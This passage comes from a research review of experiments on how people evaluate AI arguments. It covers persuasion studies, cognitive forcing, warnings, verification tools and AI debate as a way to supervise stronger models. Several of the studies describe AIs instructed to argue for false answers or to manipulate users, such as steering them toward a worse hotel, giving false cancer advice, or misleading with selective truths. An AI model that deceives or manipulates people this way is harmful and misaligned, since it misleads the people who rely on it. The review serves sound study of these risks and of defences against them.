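| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Arguments made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but much more so when it was right. Encouragingly, people seem to have learned something from the arguments about which answers were true. Engaging with an argument also carried a risk, since conversation raised the success of wrong answers by 16 percentage points. The size of the advantage for right answers is uncertain, because in the first round, when the AI had no track record, conversations for right and wrong answers were about equally persuasive (65% and 59%).

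The explanations in the headline study were less helpful. If half of the AI's verdicts are wrong, the average gap between ratings of true and false headlines is 1.08 points with labels alone and 0.94 with explanations. Explanations may have helped less in this study because of the subject. A person can follow an explanation of why a fired bullet falls as fast as a dropped one, but can't tell from an explanation whether a politician really said something.

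Some of the truth advantage may come from advisors arguing badly for wrong answers, and not from listeners' discernment. In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. Human advisors persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The truth advantage looks smaller for GPT-5 than for human advisors, but that difference could be due to chance.

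The human advisors did worst when they had to argue for a wrong answer they had rejected, persuading 26% of people. They also gave up their position in about 6% of their conversations, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. If people usually notice falsehoods because the speaker struggles to defend them, they will notice fewer when the speaker is a capable AI.

### Does distrust make people think harder?

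A reader who distrusts an AI might examine its arguments more carefully, and so better distinguish sound ones from unsound ones. Jones and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, which gave participants feedback and ended with a question they were unsure about. If distrust leads to deeper thought, the truth advantage should be larger for advisors with a worse record.

The table compares each advisor's truth advantage, measured by how far people's confidence moved toward the advisor's answer on a scale from −100 to 100. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published test statistics.

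| | Difference in truth advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, compared with always right | 14 | −12 to 40 |
| Always wrong, compared with always right | −28 | −55 to −1 |
| Right half the time, compared with always wrong | 37 | 5 to 68 |

The results don't support the idea that distrust in general leads to deeper thought. The truth advantage was smaller with an advisor that had always been wrong than with one that had always been right, which is the opposite of the prediction. Participants may have learned to treat the always-wrong advisor's advice as a sign that the other answer was correct. This strategy takes little thought, but it fails when that advisor says something true.

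People can't use this shortcut with an advisor that has been right half the time. The researchers had predicted that people would evaluate its arguments more independently than those of an advisor that was always wrong, and the last row of the table fits this prediction. If they are right, uncertainty about an AI might encourage more thought than outright distrust does.

But each comparison involved only about 80 people, and the intervals are so wide that the true differences could be very small or very large. The researchers also inferred deeper thought from the pattern of persuasion instead of measuring it. Participants' confidence on the last question averaged only 21%, so many may have known too little to find a mistake however hard they looked. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether distrust helps people who know the subject.

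Noticing that an argument is wrong doesn't always lead to distrust either. Without feedback, participants in the third experiment rejected wrong answers more often than right ones in the first four conversations, but they were no more resistant to the always-wrong advisor in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

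Even participants who reached that conclusion often kept following the advice. In the first experiment, people who had watched the advisor fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them. They also thought the advisor was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Someone who suspects only honest mistakes has less reason to ask what the advisor is trying to make them believe, or what evidence it has left out.

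## What helps people reflect well on an AI's argument?

The aid with the best evidence is a second AI that argues the other side. People have judged disputed claims more accurately when two AIs argued opposite sides than when one AI argued alone. Making people think harder has had less consistent results, and researchers have mostly tested it with AIs that made mistakes but weren't trying to mislead anyone.

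An aid to reflection can make people think harder, give them information, or both. In the earlier model, thinking harder without new information could make a skilful false argument more persuasive, whereas information such as a source or a counterargument can help people tell whether the claim is true. Feedback on an AI's past answers also provides information, but outside experiments people often never learn the right answer.

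### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions. One asked people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient. For the group without AI, the first column covers the questions that the AI got wrong for other participants.

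| | Questions the AI got wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing prevented some of the harm from wrong suggestions, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because people rejected more good suggestions too. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. When the AI was wrong, they followed its suggestion 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with it. So people seem to have become more discerning as well as more doubtful. But because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the smaller drop on correct suggestions canceled out most of the benefit.

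People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that, on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low one. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points).

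The simulated AI made mistakes but didn't argue for them, and participants could catch those mistakes by looking at the picture. Someone hearing a false medical argument usually has nothing comparable to check it against.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making people think about longer AI output before judging it. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for tasks such as summarizing a news article. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

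People who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, and people who considered a changed step gave the least accurate. That was the only clear difference in accuracy, and neither group clearly differed from people with no prompt. Looking for assumptions didn't seem to make people reject good work, since this group rejected error-free drafts least often. None of the prompts made the tasks feel more demanding.

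A regression in the same paper seems to show the opposite, with much lower odds of accurate feedback after looking for assumptions than after no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45). But it also reverses the ranking of the other groups and the finding that people were less accurate on plans with errors, so it may have predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, looking for assumptions cut the odds of a mistake by more than half, and more open-minded people made fewer mistakes. If not, looking for assumptions made accurate feedback less likely, and more open-minded people made more mistakes.

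Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found it can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically.

### Asking questions instead of explaining

An AI can also point people toward a mistake without telling them what it is. For the earlier argument that Tom must have measles because he has a fever, an AI could ask whether everyone with a fever has measles, rather than explain that other illnesses cause fevers.

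*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI questions, AI explanations and no help among 204 people judging whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Those who got questions were the best at recognizing flawed statements. They also wanted more information before making up their minds, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

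It is less clear whether the questions improved discernment. People got better at recognizing invalid statements, but they would also do so if they had become more suspicious in general. Either change could explain why they wanted more information.

The AI in this experiment was also always right, so its questions directed people's attention to the right place as well as making them think. An AI trying to mislead someone could ask questions that distract from the flaw. If it were arguing that a painkiller causes dementia, it might ask who profits from the drug instead of how many studies found no harm. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, presents the technique as a way to reduce overreliance on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

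### Warning people about persuasion

Warnings have helped people resist AIs that really were trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to an AI that tried to change their view of a political issue.

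The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37 to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference. The warning had no clear effect on people's general trust in AI, so it doesn't seem to have worked by making them distrust AI altogether.

But these experiments didn't compare true claims with false ones, and Orchinik and Rand point out that the issues mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides. People may have resisted good arguments as much as bad ones. That happened in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), where people learned how AI works by playing the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they were harder to persuade, whether the AI's aims were ethical or not. A warning also may not be enough when an AI argues about facts. Jones and colleagues warned all their participants that the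 advisor might be wrong, but it still often persuaded them of wrong answers.

A more specific warning can appear during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At set points, the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for instance by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. For some participants, a second AI monitored the conversation and appeared on screen as a cartoon dog that barked when it detected manipulation.

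Participants without the dog went along with 72% of the manipulative suggestions. Those who could dismiss its warnings went along with 54%. Those who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing went along with 63%, which was not clearly different from either. Teaching people about manipulative tactics beforehand had no clear effect. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the extra effort of writing replies was harmful, but there is no sign that it helped.

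The warnings don't seem to have taught people to recognize manipulation, because 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. The main result covers only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected good advice.

### Checking what a chatbot says

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested whether people would check false health advice. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave a false answer, in a more conversational style for some participants than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

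People found the false information about ginger more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, though a conversational style is no evidence that a claim is true. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments.

The researchers also randomly assigned people different tools for judging the answer, or none. Some saw only an icon warning that the answer might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported it, which some had to click and others could choose to click. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click did so.

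The people who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so comparing them with those who didn't could exaggerate the benefit. Requiring the click avoids this problem. But every answer was false, so we can't tell whether people became more discerning or just more doubtful in general. A tool that also confirmed true answers might raise trust in them. The chatbot also gave only one false answer and couldn't dispute the result of the check, as a persuasive AI could.

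Checking a claim helps only if the source used to check it is reliable. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's fact-checks sometimes lowered belief in true headlines and raised belief in dubious ones. Newer chatbots can search the web, but according to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), their answers then depend on how the user words the question and on the quality of what they find. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for evidence that a painkiller causes dementia may get a different answer from someone who asks what research has found about its safety. Propagandists have already got Russian disinformation into Western AI systems by publishing it online.

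It also helps if the argument is easy to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but only when checking an explanation took less effort than solving the problem alone. Few people will check 20 claims by hand, so a tool that does the searching for them could be more useful than a reminder to search.

### Hearing the other side

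An opposing AI can do some of this checking for the listener. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AIs more knowledgeable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of the model debated the claim. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the true side about half the time. Participants could question the AIs, which had reference sources to cite.

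The table shows how often participants were right. The second and third rows combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the participant's first answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| One adviser, both cases together | 61% | 60% |

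People improved by about 7 points after a debate, whether their views were mainstream or skeptical. The improvement must have come from discernment, because one debater was always right and doubting both equally would not have helped.

Debate protects people from a misleading adviser, but it also loses some of the benefit of an honest one. Based on the table, people with a single adviser who argues for the truth with probability p would be right about 37 + 47p percent of the time. That is higher than the 70% for debate only if p is above roughly 0.7. So people would do better with one adviser if they knew it was nearly always honest, and with a debate if they had no idea how honest it was. The calculation assumes that people trust a reliable adviser no more than an unreliable one.

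Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The average squared error of their confidence was 0.23 after debates and 0.34 after hearing one adviser. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing one adviser. But a session took about 11 minutes on average, a long time to spend on one claim.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate, and went from 51% to 49% among people who talked to a single adviser.

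The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the group started at 41%, which is worse than guessing, and with about 90 participants, 58% is not clearly better than guessing. However, two other groups also judged debates before discussing them. Combining all three, using group sizes inferred from the percentages, gives a more convincing rise from about 48% to 59%.

Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy further. It was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Confident judgments were more accurate. When Carro and colleagues counted only those in which people were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were correct. Letting another AI judge the debate gave mixed results. With no beliefs assigned beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

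These debates were between equally capable AIs, and the benefit may not hold when one is more capable than the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research comparing debate with three other methods of supervising AI. For a given gap in ability, debate worked best, but all four methods became less reliable as the supervised AI grew stronger.

A persuader also has no reason to invite an opponent, so the listener usually has to find one. The listener can do this easily by asking a second AI to make the best case against the first. This may be especially useful against paltering (misleading people with true statements), since an opponent can mention the 38 studies of a painkiller that the first AI left out. But the second AI has to know about those studies, and if both AIs rely on the same false source, they may argue at length without either disputing the false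 claim.
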